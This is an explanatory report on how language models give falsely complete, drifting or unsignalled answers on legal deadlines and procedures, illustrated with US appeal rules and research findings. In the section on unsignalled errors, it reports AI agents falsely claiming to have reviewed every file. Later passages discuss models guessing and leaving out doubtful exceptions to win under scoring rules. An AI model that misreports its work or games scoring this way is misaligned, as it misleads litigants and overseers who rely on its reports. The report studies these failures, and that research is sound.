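# How language models fail in high-stakes legal and administrative procedures: omitted conditions, context drift and unsignalled errors

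## What the three failures are and where they matter

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them how long they have to appeal, whether they qualify for a benefit and how a judge is likely to apply a legal test. Lawyers and officials ask similar questions at work. The models' answers are fluent even when they are wrong, and some wrong answers look exactly like right ones. These answers may leave out a condition that decides the case, give too much weight to whatever the user mentioned last, or give no sign that something is uncertain or unfinished.

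A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Developers train the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, then train it further to give useful answers. When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model may have learned a legal rule in training, and many models write out pages of reasoning before they answer, but this procedure doesn't require looking the rule up.

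The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. It holds the question, the earlier conversation, any attached documents and the answer so far. In retrieval, other software searches a collection of documents, such as statutes or an agency's manual, and adds the passages it finds to the window before the model answers. The model can then work from the current text of a rule, but it does not receive passages that the search misses.

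### Procedures, deadlines and people without lawyers

A procedural setting is a legal or administrative process in which fixed rules, steps and deadlines decide what a person may get or do. Examples include appeals and applications for asylum or unemployment benefit. The outcome depends on determinative conditions, which are requirements, exceptions or deadlines that can each change the result alone. A person who meets nine conditions out of ten may therefore still fail.

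Mistakes are often final too. The ABA Journal's *Prisoner Loses Mistaken Deadline Appeal* reports that a federal judge gave Keith Bowles, a prisoner, until February 27 to appeal when the law allowed only until February 24, and he filed two days after the legal deadline. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court majority held that the courts had no power to hear his appeal, even though he had relied on a judge's order. Someone who missed a deadline like this by relying on a chatbot's wrong date would have no better claim.

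Many of the people in these procedures have nobody to check an answer for them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites figures showing that at least one party had no lawyer in 27% of US federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019, and in about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases that reach state courts each year. It also cites a figure of 98% for tenants without lawyers in New York eviction proceedings in 2013. According to *The New Pro Se* (2026), people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, long accounted for roughly one in nine federal civil cases. A study of more than 4.5 million cases, described in Best Law Firms' *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure*, found that this share has since risen to nearly 17% and that AI-generated material contributed to the rise.

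Some of these litigants benefit from using AI. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reports that Amr Abouelmagd wrote his motions in a child-custody dispute with help from ChatGPT and won an order from a Supreme Court justice. Lou and Shin worry about who bears the errors. People without legal training leave material facts out of their questions or bury them in a long story, which makes a wrong answer more likely, and they are also the least able to recognize one.

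### Definitions, and other people's names for them

False completeness is an answer that seems complete but omits a condition that determines the outcome. Context drift occurs when the model loses or distorts relevant earlier information as a text or conversation grows, giving later details too much weight. Silent failure is an error or unfinished step that the output does not signal to the user.

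The categories overlap. A falsely complete answer is usually also a silent failure, since nothing alerts the reader to the gap. Silent failures also include a wrong date stated confidently, or a review of two hundred documents that stopped at the hundredth. An answer can omit a condition without being falsely complete if the model warns that other limits may apply and names the ones it has not covered.

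None of these terms is standard. *A Reliable Harness Is Not Enough* (Priyadarshi and Puranik, 2026), written for the legal services vendor QuisLex, uses "silent omission" for polished work whose only fault is what it lacks, which is close to false completeness as used here. It uses "boundary failure" for a correct answer to a question drawn too narrowly, and "context drift" for long automated workflows in which the original instructions lose their effect. *When Your Legal AI Hedges, It's Not Being Thorough* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Primal, uses "false completeness" and "coverage illusion" for something else. Its example is an answer about a lender's "interest" that covers five legal meanings of the word without committing to any, and so looks thorough to a reviewer. Both companies sell remedies for the problems they name, so their terms are more useful than their figures.

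### The time limit for a civil appeal

One deadline illustrates all of this. In the United States, the loser of a civil case in a federal trial court (a district court) starts an appeal by filing a short document called a notice of appeal. A statute, the U.S. Code's *Time for appeal to court of appeals*, and Rule 4(a) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure set the time limit. The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026) gives the rule's text as of March 23, 2026. That text is still current, because the amendment that the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered for December 1 changes only a form.

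The basic period is 30 days after the clerk enters the judgment. If one of the parties is the United States, a federal agency, or a federal officer or employee sued over official duties, every party has 60 days.

Certain motions restart the period to appeal. Rule 4(a)(4) lists six, including a motion for a new trial and a motion to alter or amend the judgment under Rule 59(e) of the separate Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. When a party files one of these on time, the period runs for all parties from the order that disposes of the last of them. Only a motion filed on time has this effect. A Rule 59(e) motion is due within 28 days of the judgment, and Civil Rule 6(b)(2) bars the court from extending that deadline.

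An exception chain is a rule whose exceptions have their own exceptions. For example, an appeal is due 30 days after judgment unless a party has moved to amend the judgment, but the 30-day deadline still applies if the party made that motion after day 28.

Two escape routes exist, each with its own limits:

- **Extension, Rule 4(a)(5).** The court may extend the time if the party asks no later than 30 days after the deadline and shows "excusable neglect or good cause". The extension may last until 30 days after the original deadline or 14 days after the order granting it, whichever is later.
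- **Reopening, Rule 4(a)(6).** The court may reopen the time for 14 days if the party did not receive proper notice of the judgment within 21 days of its entry and no other party would suffer prejudice. The party must ask within 180 days of the judgment or 14 days of receiving notice, whichever is earlier.

Some of these limits are also stricter than others. In *Hamer v. Neighborhood Housing Services of Chicago* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished deadlines set by statute, which no court can waive, from limits found only in court rules, which the other side can lose the right to enforce by failing to object. The cap on how long an extension may last is found only in court rules.

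Two recent appeals show how much a single condition can matter. Both concerned orders of December 4, 2024, and neither man had a lawyer when he filed. David Rudometkin had 60 days to appeal because he had sued the Secretary of the Army, and the clerk received his notice on day 69. Evangelistic Godson had 30 days because he had sued a hospital and a doctor, and he filed on day 37. Both notices were late but arrived within the further 30 days in which a party may ask for an extension. In *Rudometkin v. Driscoll* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that a late notice from a person without a lawyer can also count as a request for more time, provided it can reasonably be read as recognizing that the appeal is late, explaining why, and asking for relief. Rudometkin's notice met this condition, and the court sent his case back to the trial court on that point. Godson's did not meet it, and the court dismissed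 his appeal, even though he had filed a month sooner than Rudometkin.

### A true answer that loses the appeal

Suppose a woman without a lawyer loses a federal case against a private employer, and the clerk enters judgment on March 2, 2026. In mid-March she tells a chatbot that she wants the judge to reconsider but needs more time to write the motion, and asks how this affects her appeal. The following answer is invented for illustration:

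> You have 30 days from the entry of the judgment to file a notice of appeal with the clerk of the district court. If you first file a timely motion asking the judge to alter or amend the judgment, the 30 days run instead from the order deciding that motion. Federal courts can extend many deadlines for good cause, and it is best to ask before the deadline passes. If you miss the deadline to appeal, the court may extend it for excusable neglect or good cause.

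Every sentence is true. The woman asks for an extension, and the judge, who has also forgotten Rule 6(b)(2), gives her until April 17. She files her motion on April 15. The judge denies it on June 1, and she files her notice of appeal on June 15, within 30 days of that order.

In some courts she is two and a half months too late. Her motion was due on March 30, no judge could extend that deadline, and a late motion does not restart the time to appeal. Her time to appeal ended on April 1, and her time to request an extension ended on May 1. She cannot ask the court to reopen the appeal period, because she knew of the judgment all along. The answer omitted the 28-day limit, the ban on extending it, and the deadline for requesting more time to appeal.

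Lawyers and judges make the same mistake. *Don't Extend That Rule 59(e) Deadline!*, a law-review essay by Goodwin, a former federal court employee, gathers more than a dozen cases in which parties, including government lawyers, sought the forbidden extension or judges granted it. Courts disagree about whether a motion filed under such an extension stops the appeal clock. Goodwin cites decisions from the Seventh and Tenth Circuits holding that it does not, and others that allow it or leave the possibility open. Goodwin blames the drafting, because the prohibition is in Rule 6, a general rule about computing time, and Rule 59 does not mention it. A retrieval system could therefore fetch all of Civil Rule 59 and Appellate Rule 4, quote both correctly, and still miss the prohibition that decides the case.

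Further advice to file the notice by April 1, whatever happened to the motion, would have saved the appeal. Under Rule 4(a)(4)(B), a notice filed while a timely motion is pending takes effect once the judge rules on the motion. The rule worked differently until it was amended in 1993, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Parrish v. United States* that the amendment was meant to avoid "a trap for an unsuspecting litigant".

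### Why an omission is harder to catch than a fabrication

Omissions are harder to catch than invented citations, which have been the focus of public concern about legal AI. Invented citations are a real nuisance, and Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that one database recorded 52 rulings on improper use of AI in a single month. But a reader can look up a citation. When a party in a bankruptcy appeal cited several decisions in support of extra time, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware searched for them and said it could not find them. That check works the same way whether AI or a person produced the citations. An omission leaves no false sentence to check, so a reader who verified the hypothetical answer above line by line would find nothing wrong.

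*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on Korean judicial tasks, examines errors about a Supreme Court ruling that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked decision-making capacity. In the fabrication case, invented details reversed the ruling's outcome. In the omission case, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted a summary that gave the correct outcome but left out the Court's rebuttal of the lower court, the evidence for the finding on capacity, and the point that the plaintiff's filing remained procedurally valid.

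Automated checkers have the same difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight checker designs, each using a language model to compare a doctor's note with the transcript of the consultation. The researchers made pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single planted error, and measured how reliably each design scored the flawed note lower. On this measure, 0.5 is chance. The designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The researchers' explanation is that a missing fact "leaves no text to point at".

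Human experts may not share that difficulty in noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. Physicians know what a note should contain, and experienced appellate lawyers know what Rule 4 requires. The woman with the April deadline asked her question because she lacked that knowledge.

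The share of harm that comes from omissions is clearer in medicine than in law. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a test of the potential harm in AI recommendations on real types of specialist consultation. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors across 20 language models and four clinical tools, according to the summary of the results in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026). The proportion may well be different in legal procedure.

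Counts of this kind also depend on how a study defines an omission. *Beyond Omission* (2026) distinguishes missing critical information from information that is present but wrong or not detailed enough. In one of its questions, a user asks what to do after their files suddenly become unreadable. A model's answer in Bengali omitted the advice to disconnect the computer. It also recommended steps that could destroy the evidence, an error that a count of omissions alone would have missed.

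### Excusable neglect: when the answer is a matter of weight

A deadline has a right answer. "Excusable neglect" has only better and worse ones, because it is a multi-factor test: a legal test that weighs several considerations together, none of which decides alone. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pioneer Investment Services Co. v. Brunswick Associates Limited Partnership* (1993), a bankruptcy case about creditors whose lawyer filed their claims 20 days late. The Court told judges to consider all the relevant circumstances, including:

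- the danger of prejudice to the other side;
- the length of the delay and its potential effect on the proceedings;
- the reason for the delay, including whether the party could reasonably have controlled it;
- whether the party acted in good faith.

Even in *Pioneer*, applying the factors required judgment. The bankruptcy judge found no prejudice, disruption or bad faith, but still refused the claims because the delay had been within the creditors' control. The Supreme Court excused the delay by five votes to four, largely because the bankruptcy court's notice had put the deadline inconspicuously in an announcement of a creditors' meeting. Federal courts have also applied the test to appeal deadlines. The First Circuit, for example, used it when a group of unions sought an extension under Rule 4(a)(5).

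In practice, the reason for the delay tends to matter most. *Pioneer* warns that ignorance of the rules is not usually excusable. Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Keeps 401(k) Forfeiture Win After Lawyer Delayed Appealing* (2026) reports that a lawyer who filed two days late because of a "calendaring error" got no extension. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that a self-represented man's weak reason, confusion about the process, outweighed the remaining factors. An answer that lists the four factors correctly but treats them as equal therefore omits what a late filer most needs to know.

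Context drift can make an answer depend on the order in which a user gives the facts. For example, a user might write at the start of a long conversation that he misread the rule, then add over the next thirty messages that he was only four days late, that his opponent lost nothing because of the delay and that he acted honestly. If the latest messages dominate the answer, he will hear that his chances are good, but he might have heard that they were poor if he had given the same facts in reverse order. Neither answer contains an obvious mistake, so a reader who sees only one of them can't tell that the order of the facts produced it.

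A detail that comes up late in a conversation should sometimes change the answer. If the user mentions in message thirty that the court's notice of the judgment took 25 days to arrive, reopening the time to appeal under Rule 4(a)(6) becomes possible. If the notice took ten days, the answer should stay the same, and a model that starts counting the 30 days from the day the notice arrived has drifted.

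### When the answer gives no warning

The question "How long do I have to appeal a federal civil judgment?" is underspecified because it doesn't say whether the United States or one of its agencies or officers is a party, and the deadline depends on that. A careful adviser would ask, or give both deadlines and explain when each applies. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer in such a case, or asking for the missing fact. An answer of just "30 days" is right for most people who ask, but none of them can tell from it that it assumes the federal government is not a party.

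Language models can also leave work unfinished without saying so. They increasingly run as agents, which open files and carry out a series of steps by themselves. Suppose an agent has to read a case file of two hundred documents and report whether anyone filed a motion that restarts the appeal clock. It opens 120 documents and reports that nobody did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measured this behavior in file reviews, though not with court files. Agents explicitly claimed complete coverage in 52.8% of the reviews where they had not touched every file, and admitted the gap in 19.6%. The reviews with admissions missed more defects than the others, but their readers knew that some files still needed checking.

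### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of research cover these failures, and they address different questions. Theory explains why a system trained to predict text might omit conditions, drift from the context or fail to signal its errors, but it cannot show how often these failures happen.

Controlled tests can measure how often a failure occurs and isolate its cause, because a researcher can hold the facts fixed and change only their order, or remove one condition and see whether the answer changes. But these tests are less realistic than actual use. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks use questions that experts have already tidied, and so measure a model's best performance. Someone who tells a long story and forgets to mention the defendant may get a much worse answer.

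Studies of deployed tools and court records cover real use, but they mainly capture errors that somebody noticed. Invented citations are therefore overrepresented, because a judge can find them. An order dismissing a late appeal lists the dates but rarely records where the litigant got the wrong one.

Studies of detection test whether a person or a program can find the gap, and they need cases where the researchers already know what is missing. Trials of remedies compare results with and without a change, such as a checklist or a rule engine (software that applies formally written rules to facts and always gives the same result for the same input). A remedy may do nothing about a condition its designers forgot to include, even if it works for the others.

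All of these results describe particular models on the dates they were tested. Developers replace models within months, so a weakness measured in 2024 may be gone by the end of 2026. Only a newer test can show whether it is.

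## Why text generators omit, drift and stay silent

Explanations of the three failures can outlast any one model, because most language models share the same basic design and developers train them in similar ways. The explanations vary in strength. Researchers have proved theorems about false statements, test scoring and the influence of a word's position, all under simplifying assumptions. The explanation for omitted conditions rests mostly on how training works and on simple arithmetic.

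### Training does not count conditions

A language model gives a whole answer y a probability, given an input x, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and the tokens already written. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model to make real text as probable as possible. The loss to be reduced is the average of −log p per token, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a token with a low probability adds a lot to the loss. No term in the loss measures whether a list of conditions is complete.

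Suppose a legal guide lists seven conditions in 400 tokens, and a model assigns a 50% probability to the list ending after the sixth. The model's loss at the token where the seventh condition begins is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which adds less than 0.002 to the average loss per token over the passage. But when the model writes the list itself, it will omit the seventh condition half the time.

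The training text may be incomplete too. A model that imitated its sources perfectly would omit the 28-day limit on a motion to amend a judgment as often as they do.

A model that rarely omits any one condition can still give many incomplete answers. If an answer needs 20 conditions and the model includes each with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it includes all 20 with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one answer in three is incomplete. At 0.95 per condition, only about 36% of answers are complete. For 95% of answers to be complete, the model would have to include each condition about 99.7% of the time.

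Treating omissions as independent is a simplification. Conditions from the same paragraph of a rule tend to appear or disappear together, and an answer that opens with "You must show three things" is unlikely to list a fourth. If a rule has 20 conditions and each is missing from 2% of answers, the share of complete answers could be anywhere from 60%, if no two omissions fall in the same answer, to 98%, if they all fall in the same 2% of answers. A researcher who knows how often each condition appears therefore still has to check whole answers to find out how many are complete.

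The risk also varies with the reader. A litigant whose case depends on one of the 20 conditions has a 2% chance of not being told about it. If an agency publishes the answer for everyone, and each condition matters to at least one reader, the chance of misleading someone is 33%.

### What raters prefer and what the input lacks

After pretraining, developers usually train the language model on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the reward model inherits the raters' biases, including a frequent preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones.

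Exceptions make an answer longer and more hedged, so this preference could lead models to leave them out. This is conjecture, since raters might also reward answers that look thorough. But raters can't penalize an answer for omitting a rule they don't know, and even judges have overlooked the ban on extending the 28-day limit.

Some conditions never reach the model. For example, a retrieval search may miss a rule that bans an extension, and the model can then supply that rule only from what it learned in training. Conditions can also be lost when a conversation or document is too long for the context window, because the application may cut off the oldest messages or the last pages. Unless the application adds a note, the remaining text may not show that anything is missing.

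A better model does little to prevent omissions that occur because the search missed the decisive passage. Suppose the search finds that passage 90% of the time, and the model states the condition in 98% of answers when it has the passage and in 30% when it doesn't. The condition then appears in 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.30 ≈ 91% of answers. A model that always stated the condition when it had the passage would raise that only to 93%.

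### One reading out of several

A model can also omit a reading of the law. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe cases in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and the model settles on one, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it. Some of these terms have separate meanings, such as "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Others, such as "tall", have one meaning with an unclear boundary. The legal term "excusable neglect" also has an unclear boundary. The word "days" in an appeal deadline is not an example of ambiguity collapse, because court rules fix how to count them.

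Writing token by token makes it easy for a model to reduce an open legal question to one answer. Suppose its probabilities favor one reading of "excusable neglect" over another by 60 to 40. Once the opening sentence adopts a reading, the rest of the answer tends to follow from it, and the reader doesn't see the other reading. Another person who asks the same question may get the other reading. The model could write that the point is open to argument, but only if that sentence is a probable continuation.

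Lawyers often choose between readings too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does so: its choice applies to many users, people tend to treat its answer as final, and institutions normally settle a meaning through a procedure that others can contest. They cite an Iowa school district that in 2023 used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue under a law against books depicting "sex acts". They accept that a model must often pick one reading to be useful. Their paper classifies the possible harms but does not measure how often they occur.

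### Why the middle of a text counts for less

Context drift has a more mathematical explanation, at least in part. Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update that list in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes a weighted average of the tokens' numbers, and a causal mask limits each token's average to itself and the tokens before it. A residual connection adds the result to the token's existing numbers, so the token keeps part of its earlier content.

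Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out what the mask and the residual connections do before any training, when the model's settings are random and each token draws about equally on everything the mask allows. A text of three tokens is enough to show the effect. Applying Chowdhury's equations to it gives these shares of influence on the last token, from which the model predicts the next one:

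| Network | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no residual connection | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, no residual connection | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, each token keeps half its content | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The first token gains from extra layers because all the later tokens draw on it and pass its content on. The last token benefits from the residual connection, which carries its content straight through. The middle token has neither advantage.

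Chowdhury derives formulas for any number of layers, H. In a long text without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position x (near 0 at the start, 1 at the end) is

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

Influence grows without limit toward the start. In the middle, it is of order 1/(H−1)!, where H is the number of layers. For 24 layers, that is about 4 × 10⁻²³.

The valley in a real network is far shallower, because residual connections let content from the middle skip some of the layers. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, Chowdhury found that before training the most influential positions had roughly 100 times the influence of the least influential. The curve closely followed the full formula, which includes residual connections. After training, the ratio was about 1,000. Chowdhury attributes this increase to the training signal, which passes through the same connections and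 so is also weak in the middle.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) showed that causal masking favors early positions in deep networks. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove that influence shifts toward recent tokens when residual connections are stronger or when the positional encoding, which supplies information about word order, favors those tokens. They measured how strongly each layer mixes tokens in ten trained models and used this to predict the influence of each position. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the predictions differed from the measured pattern by 0.09 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions that left out residual connections differed by 0.62.

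Chowdhury (2026) calls the theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues (2026) partly circular, because its mixing strengths come from trained models. Herasimchyk and colleagues treat Chowdhury's network as a special case in which every layer mixes equally strongly, and point out that its advantage for the last token fades as layers are added. At half strength and 24 layers, the direct route carries 0.5²⁴ of the influence, or less than a ten-millionth. This route can therefore explain much only if real networks mix more weakly.

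Measurements inside older models support only part of the theory. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) examined four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, on ten-word passages. The advantage of recent words grew from layer to layer, while the slight advantage of early words faded. The theory predicts instead that causal masking strengthens the advantage of early words with depth. The conflict may be smaller than it looks because the method attributes influence to the position where information sits at each layer, and by the last layer everything the model uses must be at the final position. Some of the measured advantage of recent words could therefore come from early words whose content has already moved to that position.

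None of this proves that a legal answer will be wrong. Chowdhury doesn't claim that influence measures accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to failures on real tasks for later work. Training also teaches a model to pick out what matters. After training, for example, Qwen2-0.5B responded strongly at the boundaries between documents, wherever they fell.

The theory also predicts that models give more weight to the opening of the input, whereas in context drift they give too much weight to the latest details. In a chatbot, the input usually opens with the developer's instructions, before anything the user writes. A fact such as "I misread the rule" is at the end of the input when the user types it and nearer the middle thirty messages later. If the theory applies to conversations, the fact's influence should weaken even if nobody has contradicted it.

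### Whether drift keeps growing

On the usual picture, errors accumulate with every turn, so a longer conversation is always a worse one. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute this. They compare the model under test with a reference model that receives the same conversation and the user's original goal. At each turn they compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

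D = Σ q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) )

Here q(y) is the tested model's probability for a token y, and p(y) is the reference model's. D is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. In a simplified example with two possible replies, the reference model gives 90% to asking for the date of the judgment and 10% to stating a deadline, while the tested model gives 50% to each. With natural logarithms, D is 0.51.

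In their model of a conversation, D at the next turn equals the current D, plus a systematic change that depends on D, plus random noise, minus the effect of any reminder. If the systematic change lowers D when it is high and raises it when it is low, D settles around an equilibrium, where it neither rises nor falls on average. For example, if each turn removes a fifth of D's distance from the equilibrium and noise moves D by at most 0.1, D ends up within 0.5 of the equilibrium however long the conversation lasts.

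The researchers tested Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Qwen2 7B, with GPT-4.1 as the reference. In one task, the model rewrote a passage over eight turns while new requests increasingly conflicted with the original instructions. In another, it played a customer with a fixed goal in retail and airline conversations. Divergence from the reference fluctuated but did not keep rising. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%.

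These results are evidence against steady growth over the lengths tested, but weaker evidence for a pull toward equilibrium. Dongre and colleagues plotted the change in D against its current value and treated a downward slope as a sign of this pull. Pure noise around a fixed average would also produce a downward slope, of about −1, because a lower value usually follows an unusually high one. Three of their six slopes are between −0.95 and −1.05. For the larger Llama model in the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium was slightly higher with reminders than without.

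Their formula for the distance from equilibrium, which they call "interpretive", is not a general proof either. It subtracts the strength of the reminders from the noise, so strong enough reminders would make the distance negative, which is impossible.

Divergence (D) can also stabilise at a bad level. If a model loses the date of a judgment at turn five and never recovers it, D can stay flat while every later deadline is wrong. D reflects wording as well as substance, so one wrong date may hardly change it. An error that the reference model also makes does not show up in D.

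### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why models don't signal uncertainty. It explains hallucinations, which are plausible false statements, in two steps. The first, which concerns pretraining, is a proof that writing valid text is in a sense harder than recognizing it. Roughly, a model's error rate when generating text is at least twice its error rate when the same model is used to classify statements as valid or erroneous.

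Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard to classify. A pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models might make similar errors on a filing requirement peculiar to one local court, though court rules have more pattern than birthdays.

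The proof assumes error-free training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the text contains errors. The bound also weakens if the model is badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated models.

The theorem does little to explain omissions. Researchers can define errors freely under it, so incomplete answers could count, but it tests the model against errors chosen at random. With 20 conditions, a random incomplete list lacks about ten and is easy to spot, unlike the dangerous list that lacks only one. If a model includes each condition 98% of the time and each possible list counts as one text, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is less than 0.1%, while the actual rate is 33%.

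The second step explains why later training doesn't remove the guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and abstaining scores 0. A penalty for errors changes the sum. If c is the chance of being right and L is the penalty, answering scores c − L(1 − c) on average:

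| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3, the average score is 4c − 3, which is positive only when c is above 75%. With a penalty of L, it is positive only when c is above L/(1 + L). The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, and the later version in *Nature* uses 3.

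Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

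The right penalty for an error depends on how much harm the error does. If a wrong deadline does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should state the deadline only when it is more than 98% likely to be right. The penalty should also be larger for a date that is too late, which can end the case, than for one that is too early, which makes the litigant hurry.

Stating the penalty in the question did not fully solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues told four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how SimpleQA would reward abstention. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but at stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better if it had never answered.

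### Objections to the scoring account

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Some researchers argue that they are inevitable, which would make scoring a side issue, but Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic on a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Their proof shows that well-calibrated pretrained models make errors, and later training can change that.

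Guessing does not always score better than abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a blind guess is right a quarter of the time on a four-option question but may have almost no chance on an open one. On open questions, guessing beats abstaining only if the model has some information about the answer. The argument that guessing is rewarded still largely holds for legal deadlines, because 14, 30 and 60 days are all plausible guesses.

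A more serious objection is that a developer may publish accuracy figures without training the model to maximize them. Kalai and colleagues reply that scores guide the choice of data, methods and models throughout development. No theorem can establish this, because it is a claim about how companies work. The link between tests and training is direct when developers train a model on a test's questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes such training with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a response without the right number earns no reward.

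Kalai and colleagues name both incentives and missing knowledge as causes, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that they do not separate the two empirically, so the theory leaves open how much each contributes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that incentives matter, at least on mathematics problems. Its experiments rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training, and changing the size of that reward shifted the balance between right and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. These results don't show that incentives explain most wrong answers about law.

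Underspecified questions fall outside the proof. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition of an error uses only the question and the answer, so it can't count this mismatch as an error. The answer "You have 30 days" has the same defect when the user hasn't mentioned that the opponent is a federal agency. The incentive still seems to apply, because a test that accepts only "30 days" gives no credit for asking who the opponent is. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), only 5.7% of attempted answers to underspecified questions stated an assumption or noted the missing context.

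The same logic probably applies to unfinished work. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that read 120 of 200 files can lose points by admitting it, but not by claiming to have read them all. This extends the argument beyond what Kalai and colleagues prove.

Penalties for errors could make omissions worse. Kalai and colleagues count leaving out details as one way to express uncertainty. This works for a birthday, because any reader can tell that "sometime in autumn" is less precise than a date. A model can also avoid a penalty for a false statement by dropping the exception it is least sure of, but the answer then looks complete, and the person relying on it doesn't learn about the exception or that there was any doubt.

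## Controlled tests of missed conditions and exceptions

A model that omits conditions when it works from memory might still apply them reliably when the rule is in its prompt. Researchers test this by giving the model the full rule and all the relevant facts, then comparing its answer with the known correct one. This rules out failed searches and facts omitted by the user as causes of a wrong answer.

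Real laws complicate these tests because a model's training data may include the law and answers to questions about it. For *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) therefore wrote simple statutes of their own. GPT-3 did poorly even on straightforward questions about them. GPT-3 is now obsolete, but inventing a statute is still a good way to separate reasoning from memory.

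### The spacecraft statute

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) used an invented statute to test exception chains. All three are affiliated with Aethis, which sells a rule engine, so they have a commercial interest in showing that language models get such rules wrong. They have published their scenarios, the prompts given to each model and their results for others to check.

The researchers wrote 225 scenarios: 56 on the knowledge requirement for British citizenship, 43 on its English-language requirement, 68 on a fictional Spacecraft Crew Certification Act and 58 on a fictional insurance policy for construction projects. Each model received the full text of the rules and a list of facts, such as the applicant's age and flight hours. It had to decide whether the applicant qualified and explain why. They normally ran each scenario three times and counted the majority answer.

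The fictional Act requires crew members to be ready for flight, with nested exceptions:

- A: the applicant has at least 500 flight hours and a pilot licence.
- B: an applicant aged 60 or over doesn't need A.
- C: an orbital mission cancels the exemption in B.
- D: an applicant with at least 1,000 flight hours doesn't need A, whatever their age or mission.

An applicant therefore passes this part of the Act if

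(B and not C) or D or A

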